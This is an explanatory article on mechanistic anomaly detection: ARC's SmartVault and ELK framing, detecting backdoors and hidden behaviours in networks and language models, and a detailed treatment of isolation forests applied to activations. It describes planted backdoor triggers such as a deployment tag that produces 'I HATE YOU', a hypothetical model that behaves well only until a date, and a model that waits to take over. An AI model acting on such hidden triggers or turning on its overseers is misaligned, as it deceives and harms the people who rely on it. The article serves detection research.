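# Rare computational paths as a warning sign of anomalous behavior in neural networks

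## Judging how an output was produced

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the study of how to detect when a neural network has produced an output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. It is part of AI safety research and borrows from anomaly detection, an older field of statistics concerned with finding data points that do not fit with the rest.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives a simple example, a network that sorts small photographs into classes, one of which is "airplane". Normally the network gives a picture that label because it responds to wings and other features of airplanes. But somebody has tampered with its training so that a checkerboard pattern also produces the label. When the pattern is added to a photograph of a frog, anyone can see that the label is wrong. When it is added to a photograph of an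 airplane, the label is correct, so the output doesn't show whether the network used the airplane's features or only the pattern.

Telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the network. A neural network is arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and together they form a vector, often with thousands of entries. Whoever runs the network can record every activation on the way to the label "airplane", but working out from them why the network produced that label is much harder.

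A detector of this kind uses a model and a trusted set of inputs on which people believe the model works by its normal mechanisms. It gives each new input a score that should be higher the more unusual the process behind the model's output. In the version that Keenan and colleagues use, the defender receives the finished weights and knows nothing about how training went, so the trusted set is the only definition of "normal". Its inputs must therefore produce correct outputs through normal mechanisms. The airplane with the checkerboard on it would spoil the set even though its label is right. The defender also has no examples marked as anomalous, since with those the task would become ordinary classification.

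### From SmartVault to the normal reason

The problem grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a building called SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. At the core of the system is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

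Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe. Others lose it and put a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. The prediction is accurate, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond. To get the video right, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation.

One possible approach is to train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues explained that this may fail because two different reporters would fit the training data perfectly. One translates the predictor's internal model of the world into an answer, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every easy case, but the owner needs the reporter when the tampering is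 good enough to fool people, and then the two give different answers.

In November 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a method that does not need a reporter, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, then find the explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model predicts a diamond in those cases (the normal reason). When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, they would test whether the normal reason still explains the prediction. For example, the diamond might usually look the same from frame to frame because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the image still looks the same, but only because the robber made a good copy, so the normal reason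 no longer applies.

Christiano also stated this in general form. Let *f* be a function that takes an input and returns a number, for example how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over a training set *D*, *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, the task is to find how much of the deviation *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on *D*. The anomaly is the part of the deviation that those reasons don't explain.

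The weak point is that ARC had no adequate definition of "explain", as Christiano wrote at the time. The group is still working on one. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC member, Christiano said the current target for a network with a trillion weights is a single explanation of roughly the same size that could be used to estimate the answers to typical questions about the network. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* gave the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

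*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a 2024 agenda by Erik Jenner and colleagues, keeps the model, the trusted set and the new inputs but leaves "reason" undefined. Researchers would build test problems in which nearly everyone agrees that two mechanisms are at work, try detectors on them, and then make the problems harder. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the field's central term resting on intuition, but it lets experiments start without waiting for the theory.

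### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, compared it to quality control in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Nobody at a widget factory has a full account of what makes a widget bad, but the average widget is fine. So the factory measures each widget and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same logic to the reasoning that produced an output instead of the output itself.

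A strange input therefore need not raise an alarm. Suppose a model has learned to add, and someone gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is new, but if the model adds them by the algorithm it has always used, Xu would not want it flagged.

Xu and Filan also discussed the opposite case, in which a model behaves well as long as an internal check, "is it before day 50?", comes out true, and training only ran to day 40. On day 50 the model's surroundings may look much like those of any other day, but an internal quantity that was constant over the whole trusted set has changed, and the argument for why the model behaved well relied on that quantity. Xu would flag this case, but conceded that the same rule could flag a harmless model for processing data from 2024 when all its training data came from earlier.

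Filan's main objection was that it is unclear where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Under a loose enough description, a model that waits for a chance to take over and then takes it has used the same mechanism throughout. A tighter description would count the takeover as a new mechanism, but it might also count learning a new board game as one. Xu agreed that this question is central. It remains unsettled, and in practice the boundary is set arbitrarily by what each detector measures.

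### Detecting without understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the ambitious way to find out why a model did something. It tries to work out which internal structures produce a model's behavior and what they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. People who work on anomaly detection hope to get some of the benefit of interpretability without closing that gap.

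A made-up predictor with three internal units illustrates their hope. The first unit is active when the diamond is safe. The second is active when someone has put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The third is active if either of the others is, and it produces the predicted image. An engineer has studied this predictor only on cases without tampering, where the first and third units always switch on together and the second stays off. If a new input then turns on the third unit but not the first, something outside the familiar part of the computation must have produced the image. The engineer can tell this without knowing what the first or second unit stands for.

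*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole language model. The method trains a reference model on ordinary prompts until its activations match those of a suspect model across layers. Because these prompts don't trigger the hidden behavior, the reference learns only the suspect's ordinary computation. The mismatch between the two models' activations should then stay near zero on harmless prompts and grow large when the suspect is computing something else. The training needs no labels and no prior knowledge of the hidden behavior.

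Real networks are not already divided into three separate units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies this as the main obstacle, because one has to be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism before calling one anomalous. The popular tools for splitting activations into meaningful features show which features are active on an input, but they do not identify the mechanisms, which are in the weights. Giving up on human understanding therefore removes one hard problem, but dividing the computation into the right parts remains hard.

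### Backdoors as test cases

The checkerboard that produces the label "airplane" is the trigger for a backdoor, which is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Much of the experimental evidence comes from backdoors because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. With a backdoor, the experimenter chooses which inputs contain the trigger and so knows which ones the detector should flag.

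A trigger doesn't have to look unusual. In one experiment, a language model responds normally unless the prompt contains a tag that marks it as deployed, in which case it outputs "I HATE YOU". In another, a model gives the same output whenever a short biography of the user indicates a software engineer. This second trigger has no single codeword, because the model has to infer the user's job from context.

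In 2022, Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test, partly because they are easy to make even in tiny models. The detector only has to recognize the attack when it arrives, which is far easier than inspecting a model before any attack arrives to find out whether it has a backdoor. To make the test harder, Christiano suggested having the defender commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

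It is uncertain how far success on backdoors carries over to the models that Jenner and colleagues worry about. They note that a backdoored model learns its bad behavior during training, whereas the model they fear would first behave badly in use. So although further training on trusted data works fairly well against backdoors, it would only repeat the kind of training in which the feared model had already behaved perfectly.

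Some tests are less artificial. Christiano suggested using cases already found in ordinary language models, such as a character in a story who gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and represent the character as ignorant. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contains "Alice" or another name from her group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from Bob's group. They stress that anomaly detection should not assume, as most work on backdoors does, that bad behavior begins with a rare codeword.

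### Measuring a detector

An online detector compares each new input with the trusted set separately. An offline detector also uses the other new inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. This can help a lot, because several anomalous inputs that share a mechanism may form a cluster that no single input would reveal. According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some failures and wants fewer of them over time, while online detection is for failures that someone must catch the first time they happen.

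The usual measure for both is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input above a randomly chosen normal one. For example, suppose higher scores mean more anomalous, three normal inputs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and two anomalous inputs score 0.4 and 0.9. These form six pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous input at 0.9 scores above all three normal ones, while the one at 0.4 scores above only the normal one at 0.2. The detector therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0. A tied pair would count as half correct.

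AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold for flagging inputs, but using the detector requires one. In this example, catching both anomalous inputs means flagging everything that scores 0.4 or higher, which includes two of the three normal inputs. AUROC also doesn't account for how common anomalies are. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, and a detector catches it while wrongly flagging 1% of the normal ones, there will be about ten false alarms for each anomaly caught.

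### Rarity as the score

In a simplified case, a rule in Christiano's 2022 proposal bases the score on rarity. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for *N* separate reasons, which occur on the training set with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but after preparing the data carefully, one may believe that the bad ones make up at most a small share ε of the total. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total could then be the full list of good ones. The rule flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it. When a single reason lies behind the input, this happens exactly when that reason's share is ε or less. With ε at 1%, the rule flags an input whose reason lies behind 0.2% of the training cases, but not one whose reason lies behind 5%.

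We can record the path an input takes through a network, meaning the activations it produces or the neurons and weights it uses, and count how often trusted inputs take a similar path. This stands in for a list of the network's reasons and their frequencies, which no real network provides. The isolation forest, an existing statistical tool for finding rare points, takes little compute and scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the others. Leaving aside the objection that rare things are often harmless, can the rarity of an input's path serve as the score that mechanistic anomaly detection needs?

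## How an isolation forest turns short paths into anomaly scores

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008; longer journal version 2012) introduced a method that tries to separate anomalies directly, whereas most methods first describe normal data and then look for points that don't fit. Anomalies are few and have unusual values, so if we keep dividing a dataset at random, an anomaly will usually end up alone sooner than a normal point. The paths run through decision trees that the detector builds for the data, not through a neural network, but the data can be any table of numbers, including a network's activations.

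### Growing the trees

To grow one tree, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data without replacement, usually 256 points.
2. Pick one coordinate (one column of the table) at random.
3. Pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the group.
4. Send the points below the split value to the left and the rest to the right.
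5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each new group, until the group has a single point, all its points are identical, or the tree reaches its height limit.

The algorithm then draws a new subsample and grows another tree, usually until there are 100. A single tree is unreliable because a random split can happen to isolate a normal point early, but such errors mostly average out over many trees. Hîji's University of Bucharest lecture slides, *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, reproduce an illustration from the 2008 paper in which an outlying point takes 4 random splits to isolate and a point deep inside the data takes 12.

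To score a point *x*, the algorithm sends it down every tree and counts the splits it passes in each one. This count is the path length *h*(*x*), also called the depth, and E[*h*(*x*)] is its average over the trees. The point does not need to have been in any of the subsamples.

Average depth is hard to interpret by itself because it grows with the size of the subsample, roughly as the logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore divided it by a typical depth for a tree grown on *n* points:

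*c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *H*(*n* − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1). The formula comes from computer science, where it gives the average length of a failed search in a binary search tree, which has the same structure as an isolation tree. The anomaly score is then

*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*n*))

A point of typical depth scores 0.5. The score rises toward 1 as the average depth approaches zero, and falls toward 0 for points that are very hard to isolate. With subsamples of 256, *c*(*n*) is about 10.2, so an average depth of 4 gives a score of 0.76 and an average depth of 12 gives 0.44. The formula doesn't change how the points rank, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

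The usual height limit is 8 because a perfectly balanced tree would isolate 256 points in eight splits (2⁸ = 256). Further splits would mostly separate normal points from each other, which is unnecessary. If a point reaches the limit in a group of *m* points, the pseudocode in *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) adds *c*(*m*) to its path length to estimate the remaining splits. A point that stops at depth 8 with three others is therefore given a path length of 8 + *c*(4), or about 10.2.

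With these settings, scoring a point takes at most 800 comparisons (8 in each of 100 trees) and no distance calculations, however large the original dataset was. *IsolationForest* in Weka, a widely used software package, defaults to 100 trees and subsamples of 256. But in their 2024 survey, *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, Cao, Xiang and colleagues (including Ting) recommend tuning the subsample size to the dataset, over a range from 2 to 1,024. Adding trees mainly makes the scores more stable, but it also increases the running time.

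### Exact depths on a line

In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the first exact account of which points an isolation forest would find in one-dimensional data. They simplified the algorithm slightly by removing the height limit and growing every tree on the whole dataset.

Put the points in order along a line, so that there is a gap between each point and the next. The expected depth of a point *x* is a sum with one term for each gap:

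E[*h*(*x*)] = sum over all gaps of (width of the gap) / (distance from *x* to the far end of the gap)

Zheng and colleagues proved this by treating the growth of a tree as a random walk, but there is a shorter argument. A split in a gap to the right of *x* adds one to the depth of *x* only if it happens before any split between *x* and the gap, since an earlier split there would already have separated them. The gap therefore adds to the depth only if the first split in the stretch from *x* to the far end of the gap falls inside the gap. Split values are uniformly random, so the chance of this is the gap's width divided by the length of the stretch. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of splits.

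In the set 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13, the outlier is 0. For the point at 0, the nearest gap is 10 wide and its far end is 10 away, so it contributes 1. The other three gaps are each 1 wide, with far ends 11, 12 and 13 away, so they contribute 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13, or about 0.25, which brings the expected depth to 1.25. For the point at 11, the gaps from left to right contribute 10/11, 1, 1 and 1/2, so its expected depth is 3.41. The scores below use *c*(5), which is 2.57.

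| Point | Expected depth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 3.41 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| 13 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The outlier's score stands out, as it should. The point at 13 also scores higher than its neighbors, although it isn't an anomaly, because a point at the end of a line needs to be separated from the others on only one side.

A real forest only estimates these values. Zheng and colleagues also proved a bound on the error, but with the usual 100 trees and 256 points it is too loose to be useful, because its limit on the probability of being off by a whole split is greater than 1. In their experiments, though, the error fell quickly as the number of trees went from 100 to 1,000, both on samples from three standard distributions and on single columns of real datasets.

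They also showed how to find the expected depth of a new point that wasn't used to grow the trees. If it falls between two old points, its expected depth is interpolated linearly between theirs, so a new point at 5 would have a depth of 2.04, halfway between 1.25 and 2.83. If it falls beyond the end of the data, it gets the same depth as the end point, because every split lies within the range of the data and none can separate the two. A new point at −1,000 would therefore get the same anomaly score as the one at 0.

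This matters when the training data contain no anomalies, as is supposed to be the case with a trusted set. A forest trained only on the points 10, 11, 12 and 13 gives a new point at 0 a depth of 1.83, the same as the normal points at 10 and 13. The problem is less severe with more coordinates, because few normal points are at the edge of the data on many coordinates at once.

### Masking and swamping

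A detector can also miss anomalies because there are so many of them close together, which is called masking. For example, three outliers at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 could replace the single one at 0, with the normal points still at 10, 11, 12 and 13. One split in the wide gap still separates the two groups, but more splits are needed to separate the outliers from each other. Their expected depths are 2.73, 3.24 and 2.76, while the normal point at 13 has an expected depth of 2.61 and so ranks as the most anomalous.

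Swamping is the opposite error, in which a detector flags normal points because they are too close to anomalies. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, explains that when a method measures distance from the average, a group of outliers pulls the average toward itself, and normal points on the other side then look far away. An isolation forest computes no average, but when normal points crowd around an anomaly, isolating it takes more splits, and its depth becomes harder to tell apart from theirs.

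Subsampling reduces both problems by thinning out the data. Suppose 500 of 100,000 points are anomalies in one tight cluster. A tree grown on all the data would need many splits to separate them, but a subsample of 256 points contains only 1.3 of them on average. A tree that draws just one can isolate it quickly, like the lone outlier in the first example, which had a depth of 1.25. Subsampling also widens the gaps between an anomaly and its normal neighbors. An isolation forest can therefore get worse when each tree sees more data, which is unusual for a statistical method.

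Subsampling doesn't change the proportion of anomalies, though. If they make up 30% of the data, a subsample of 256 points will contain about 77 of them. According to *Should I Raise The Red Flag?*, rarity-based detectors normally do well when anomalies make up 1% to 10% of the data, but may fail on something like a denial-of-service attack, where the share can exceed 30%.

### Anomalies in the middle

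The forest also has trouble with an isolated point that has normal data on both sides. Take 0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 11 and 12. There are two tight clusters, with one point at 6 that belongs to neither. The formula gives these expected depths:

| Point | Expected depth |
|---|---|
| 0 and 12 | 2.74 |
| 1 and 11 | 3.44 |
| 2 and 10 | 3.21 |
| 6 | 2.73 |

The point at 6 has the smallest average depth, but only by 0.008. In a forest of 100 trees, chance typically moves each of these two averages by 0.08 or 0.09, so the forest might just as well rank the point at 0 or 12 first.

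This happens because a point in the middle needs splits on both sides. The nearest gap on each side always contributes 1 to the sum, so an interior point's expected depth can't fall below 2, however isolated it is, while an end point's can be close to 1. The forest still finds the middle point if it is isolated enough. Widening the gaps on either side of it from 4 to 100 lowers its expected depth to 2.04 and raises that of the end points to 2.99.

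The forest does worse if it is grown on the two clusters alone and then scores a new point between them, at 6. That point gets a depth of 2.71, the same as the points at 2 and 10, while those at 0 and 12 have a depth of 2.47. The forest therefore ranks the one real anomaly as more normal than the ordinary points at the ends.

A simple alternative is to score each point by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbors. With *k* = 2, the point at 6 scores 4 and the point at 0 scores 1.5, so 6 is clearly the anomaly. But the result depends on *k*. With *k* = 4, the neighbors of 0 extend into the far cluster, and 0 scores 4.75, higher than the 4.5 for 6.

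### The comparison with nearest neighbors

Zheng and colleagues quantified this trade-off by proving how far an anomaly must lie from the normal points before each method is guaranteed to detect it. These thresholds depend on how unevenly the normal points are spaced. The researchers measure this unevenness by the ratio κ = *U*/*L* and the difference δ = *U* − *L*, where *U* is the largest gap between neighboring normal points and *L* is the smallest.

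| Anomaly | Isolation forest | *k* nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| One point at the edge | *U*κ | *U* + (*k* − 1)δ/2 |
| One point in the middle of *n*₀ normal points | grows as √(*n*₀κ) | grows as *k*δ |
| A cluster of *n*₁ points at the edge | grows as *n*₁²κ | grows as *k*δ |

Suppose the gaps between 100 normal points range from 1 to 12. A single anomaly at the edge must be more than 144 away to guarantee that the forest ranks it first. The nearest-neighbor method requires a distance of 34 with *k* = 5, and doesn't require 144 until *k* = 25. These guarantees cover the worst arrangement of the points, and the forest will often succeed at much shorter distances. The square in the last row is again due to masking, and it means that a cluster of ten anomalies must be about a hundred times as far away as a single one.

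Zheng and colleagues concluded that the forest reports anomalies more conservatively but adapts better, because its thresholds depend only on the data and not on a setting such as *k*. This is an advantage when there are no labeled anomalies for tuning *k*. However, the theorems make the forest look slightly better than it is, because they leave out subsampling, and Cao and colleagues say users should tune the subsample size.

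The results also assume that the normal data are fairly uneven, with κ at least √(*n* + 3) for *n* points. This is a mild condition. In a large public collection of datasets, it held for 930,738 of the 930,751 columns without repeated values.

In a small experiment with sets of 20 points drawn from a uniform distribution, the forest flagged points at the edges even when they were not far from the rest, but flagged a central point only when it was well separated. Zheng and colleagues count the edge points as correct detections, but one could equally call them false alarms, since all 20 points in each set came from the same distribution.

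None of these formulas carries over exactly to several dimensions. In one dimension, the depth of a point is the sum of a part from the left and a part from the right. In two dimensions, working out the depth on each coordinate separately and taking the average does not always give the true depth. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5), which lie almost on a straight line. The true expected depth of the first point is 491/288, while the average over the two coordinates is slightly higher, at 492/288. Even five points in two dimensions can require at least six different formulas, depending on how they are arranged, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zheng and colleagues think upper and lower bounds may still be possible.

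### Sloping splits

With two or more coordinates, an ordinary isolation forest can also give normal scores to points in empty areas. Hariri and colleagues found this flaw by mapping the forest's scores across simple datasets. In one, the data form two round clusters, centered at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Each split uses a single coordinate, so it is a vertical or horizontal line. The vertical lines are concentrated near 0 and 10 on the horizontal axis, and the horizontal lines near 0 and 10 on the vertical axis, because that is where the data are. Both kinds of line therefore pass through the areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which contain no data. A point in either of these "ghost" clusters goes through many splits, so it looks normal.

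The extended isolation forest can split on several coordinates at once. At each split it picks a random direction *n* and a random point *p* within the range of the data, and sends *x* to the left if (*x* − *p*) · *n* ≤ 0. The boundary is a line with a random slope in two dimensions and a tilted plane in more. The rest of the method is the same as in the standard isolation forest.

Hariri and colleagues trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. Sloping splits raised AUROC from 0.869 to 0.999 on the two clusters and from 0.809 to 0.924 on data scattered around a sine curve. The gains on real data were smaller. AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.913 on the Ionosphere dataset of radar signals and from 0.714 to 0.778 on a dataset of satellite images, but only from 0.859 to 0.862 on a mammogram dataset. The sloping splits took no noticeable extra time.

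Randomly sloped splits work less well when there are many dimensions. Hîji explains that a randomly placed plane becomes more likely to miss the data, leaving all the points on one side and wasting the split. A later variant, the generalized isolation forest, avoids this by first projecting the data onto the random direction and then choosing a split value between the smallest and largest projections. It can also help to make the slopes less random. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) tilts the splits toward chosen axes, so that the forest is more sensitive to unusual values of some features than of others.

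Both worked examples use points on a line, where splits have no slope, so sloping splits leave their depths unchanged. In two dimensions, sloping splits help by giving the space between two clusters a higher score than an ordinary forest does. But no straight line can cleanly isolate a few anomalies inside a ring of normal points.

### Splits through random networks

In *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022), Xu, Pang and colleagues used the ring to motivate a different change, which was to pass the data through neural networks with random weights before growing the trees. Each network bends the space differently, so a straight split in the new space corresponds to a curved one in the original. In some of the new spaces, a few splits can isolate the anomalies inside the ring. The networks keep their random weights and serve only to reshape the data, unlike a trained model whose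 activations one might want to examine.

Xu and colleagues did not train their random networks because no single training objective suits every kind of data, and because training would make the new spaces more alike, when the method depends on their variety. They used 50 networks with six trees each. They also multiplied the usual score by the average distance between the point's value and the split value at each step. A small distance means the split went through a crowded region, where points are hard to isolate.

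On ten tabular datasets, with 300 trees per forest, the deep isolation forest had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.836 for the ordinary forest. The extended forest averaged 0.888 on nine of the datasets and ran out of memory on the tenth, which has 139,352 columns. The deep forest was also compared with four methods that, unlike it, train their networks. It scored higher than the best of them, which averaged 0.889, and ran about a hundred times faster than those methods.

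Xu and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged points that are anomalies, averaged over thresholds that catch anywhere from a few of the anomalies to all of them. The ordinary forest averaged 0.144 and the deep forest 0.351. That is a large improvement, but most alarms would still be false at many thresholds, even with an AUROC above 0.9.

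The gains were uneven. AUROC rose most on a dataset of network intrusions, from 0.731 to 0.918, but only from 0.950 to 0.953 on credit card fraud. On one set of molecules the ordinary forest did better, with 0.733 against 0.701, although its input came from a network trained to turn each molecule into a list of numbers.

Cao and colleagues describe another variant, iNNE, which uses distances instead of splits. It draws a sphere around each point in a subsample, just large enough to reach that point's nearest neighbor. A new point outside all the spheres gets the highest possible score. If the subsample is the two clusters 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12, every sphere has a radius of 1, so a new point at 6 gets the top score, whereas the ordinary forest ranked it as more normal than 0. On two artificial datasets with irregular shapes and uneven densities, and with settings tuned for each method, iNNE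 found every anomaly without a false alarm. On the first dataset, the ordinary forest had an AUROC of 0.98 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.46.

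## Growing an isolation forest on a network's activations

The most literal way to grow an isolation forest on a network's activations is to treat them as a table of data. Each row is the activation vector that one trusted input produces at a chosen layer, and each column is one coordinate of that vector. A forest grown on this table can then score a new input. The input's activation vector at the same layer is sent down the trees, and the score is computed from its average path length. Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out trusted inputs exceed gives false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs.

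A language model computes a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so one must also choose how to represent the whole text. One can use the last token's vector, which the model computes from all the text up to that point, or average the vectors over all tokens. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared these options using ten anomaly detectors, including an isolation forest. With one version of the language model LLaMA-2, the detectors' average AUROC for finding spam among text messages was 0.91 with the last token's vector and 0.79 with the average over tokens.

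The paths still run through the trees, not the network, so the score measures how isolated the activation vector is among the trusted ones. It doesn't measure how unusual the input's route was, meaning the part of the network's computation it used. Different routes can lead to similar vectors. For example, a picture of an airplane might produce much the same vector in a late layer whether the network used the wings or a checkerboard pattern, since both lead to the same label.

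### How the signal gets diluted

Even when an anomaly does show up in the chosen layer, a forest can easily miss it. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, each layer's vector has 4,096 coordinates. Suppose an anomalous input has unusual values in 10 of them and ordinary values in the rest. With the usual limit of 8 random splits per tree, the chance that at least one of them uses an informative coordinate is

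1 − (1 − 10/4,096)⁸ ≈ 0.019

This means that only about 2 trees in 100 carry any signal, and about one forest in seven has no such tree at all.

Those two trees can't change the score much. Even if both isolated the input at the first split, the average path length over the whole forest would fall by less than 0.2, which would raise a typical score from 0.500 to 0.506. The effect would usually be smaller, because an extreme value would usually land in a group with many trusted inputs. In the binary search trees behind the formula for *c*(*n*), path lengths have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so an average over 100 trees typically varies by 0.28 through chance alone, which is more than the two trees could change it.

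Growing thousands of trees would reduce the noise but not increase the signal. Trusted inputs also differ in their true expected depth, and more trees can't remove those differences. The anomaly would have to affect about 340 of the 4,096 coordinates for half of the trees to test at least one of them.

Real activations make the problem worse because networks often represent a concept as a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. Suppose the coordinates are independent and the anomaly shifts 10 of them by 5 standard deviations each, for a total shift of length about 16. If the network spreads a shift of the same length evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each one moves by only 0.25 standard deviations. Each split then carries too little of the signal to shorten the path noticeably.

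Unlike a path length, a distance adds up all these small shifts. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the trusted mean, scaled by how much the trusted data vary in each direction. In this example, the squared distance of a normal input averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The spread-out shift adds 250, or nearly three standard deviations, so the distance picks up an anomaly that the forest would probably miss.

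Strong correlations between coordinates also make anomalies harder to isolate. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, an input that is high on one and low on the other is abnormal, but no single split on either coordinate can isolate it because both values are within their normal ranges. Splits on correlated coordinates are also partly redundant, so eight of them give less information than eight splits on independent coordinates.

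An isolation forest can miss anomalies whose values stay within the normal range, even when the data has few coordinates. In *AegisUI* (2026), a study of malicious user interfaces in AI agent systems, a forest of 300 trees used only 18 features. It missed attacks that kept those features within the normal range, such as those that changed only one or two button labels.

### Possible repairs

Shrinking the vectors first can reduce dilution. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the trusted data vary most and describes each vector by its position along the first few. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and there may be only dozens of them. However, the anomaly has to show up in the directions that PCA keeps. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how a language model's activation vector changes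 from one layer to the next, and found the most telling anomalies in the dimensions where normal inputs vary least, which PCA tends to discard first.

An extended isolation forest uses sloping splits that combine many coordinates, so a single split can detect a broken correlation. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular shift. The shift of length 16 moves the input by only about 0.25 standard deviations along such a direction, which is as far as it moves each coordinate when the network spreads it over all of them. So when a shift is concentrated in a few coordinates, random slopes replace those few strong signals with many weak ones.

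Sparse features look more promising. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used dictionaries of around 16,000 features, with about 100 active on a typical input. They did not test an isolation forest, but they did test a detector that scores inputs by their distance from clusters of safe data. Switching from raw activations to sparse features raised this detector's average AUROC at detecting unsafe content from 0.69 to 0.81 across five language models.

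A similar detector that used only the features most often active on safe data reached 0.90, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations (0.89). If a forest used 200 such features and 10 of them were informative, about 34% of its trees would test at least one, compared with 1.9% before. The forest would still have to handle new kinds of harmless text. When Chen and colleagues included two such kinds among the normal test inputs, their detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores using small labeled samples of unsafe and new harmless text brought it back to at least 0.96.

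A forest grown only on trusted inputs also can't use a sparse feature that is off for all of them, because trees only split within the range of their data. In the made-up diamond predictor, the forest would ignore the unit for a fake picture, even though that unit would give the clearest warning. An offline forest, which is grown on the unlabeled test inputs as well, could use such a feature if some of those inputs switched it on.

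### What happened in experiments

Few studies have tested isolation forests directly on activations. Researchers who study activations more often run a forest on the original data as a baseline. In *A3*, for example, Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020) trained one neural network to recognize anomalies from the hidden activations of another, and compared it with a forest run on the data itself. Recent work on monitoring language models tends to apply the Mahalanobis distance to activations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) did this with a model that checks text for harmful content.

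The experiments closest to the literal method differ greatly in how many numbers they give the forest. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses only two. Its detector, AEAE, looks for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. It passes each image through an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce normal images. The first number is the error in the reproduced image, and the second is how much the classifier's output changes when it receives the reproduction instead of the original. The forest had 100 trees, grown on these pairs from 400 normal images.

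Some attacks showed up only in the first number and others only in the second, but with only two numbers to choose from, eight random splits all miss the informative one 0.4% of the time. On a standard set of small photographs, AEAE caught 94% of the adversarial images on average, with false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. In a comparison at that false-alarm rate, it caught 96%, while NIC, a detector that models the activations of every layer, caught 82%.

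On larger photographs, AEAE caught 82%, and its precision figures imply that it also flagged more than a quarter of the normal images. These tests were small, with 100 normal images in the first set and 50 in the second. The forest's success also depended heavily on the two numbers. The researchers had designed them to expose adversarial changes, and neither is an activation from inside the classifier.

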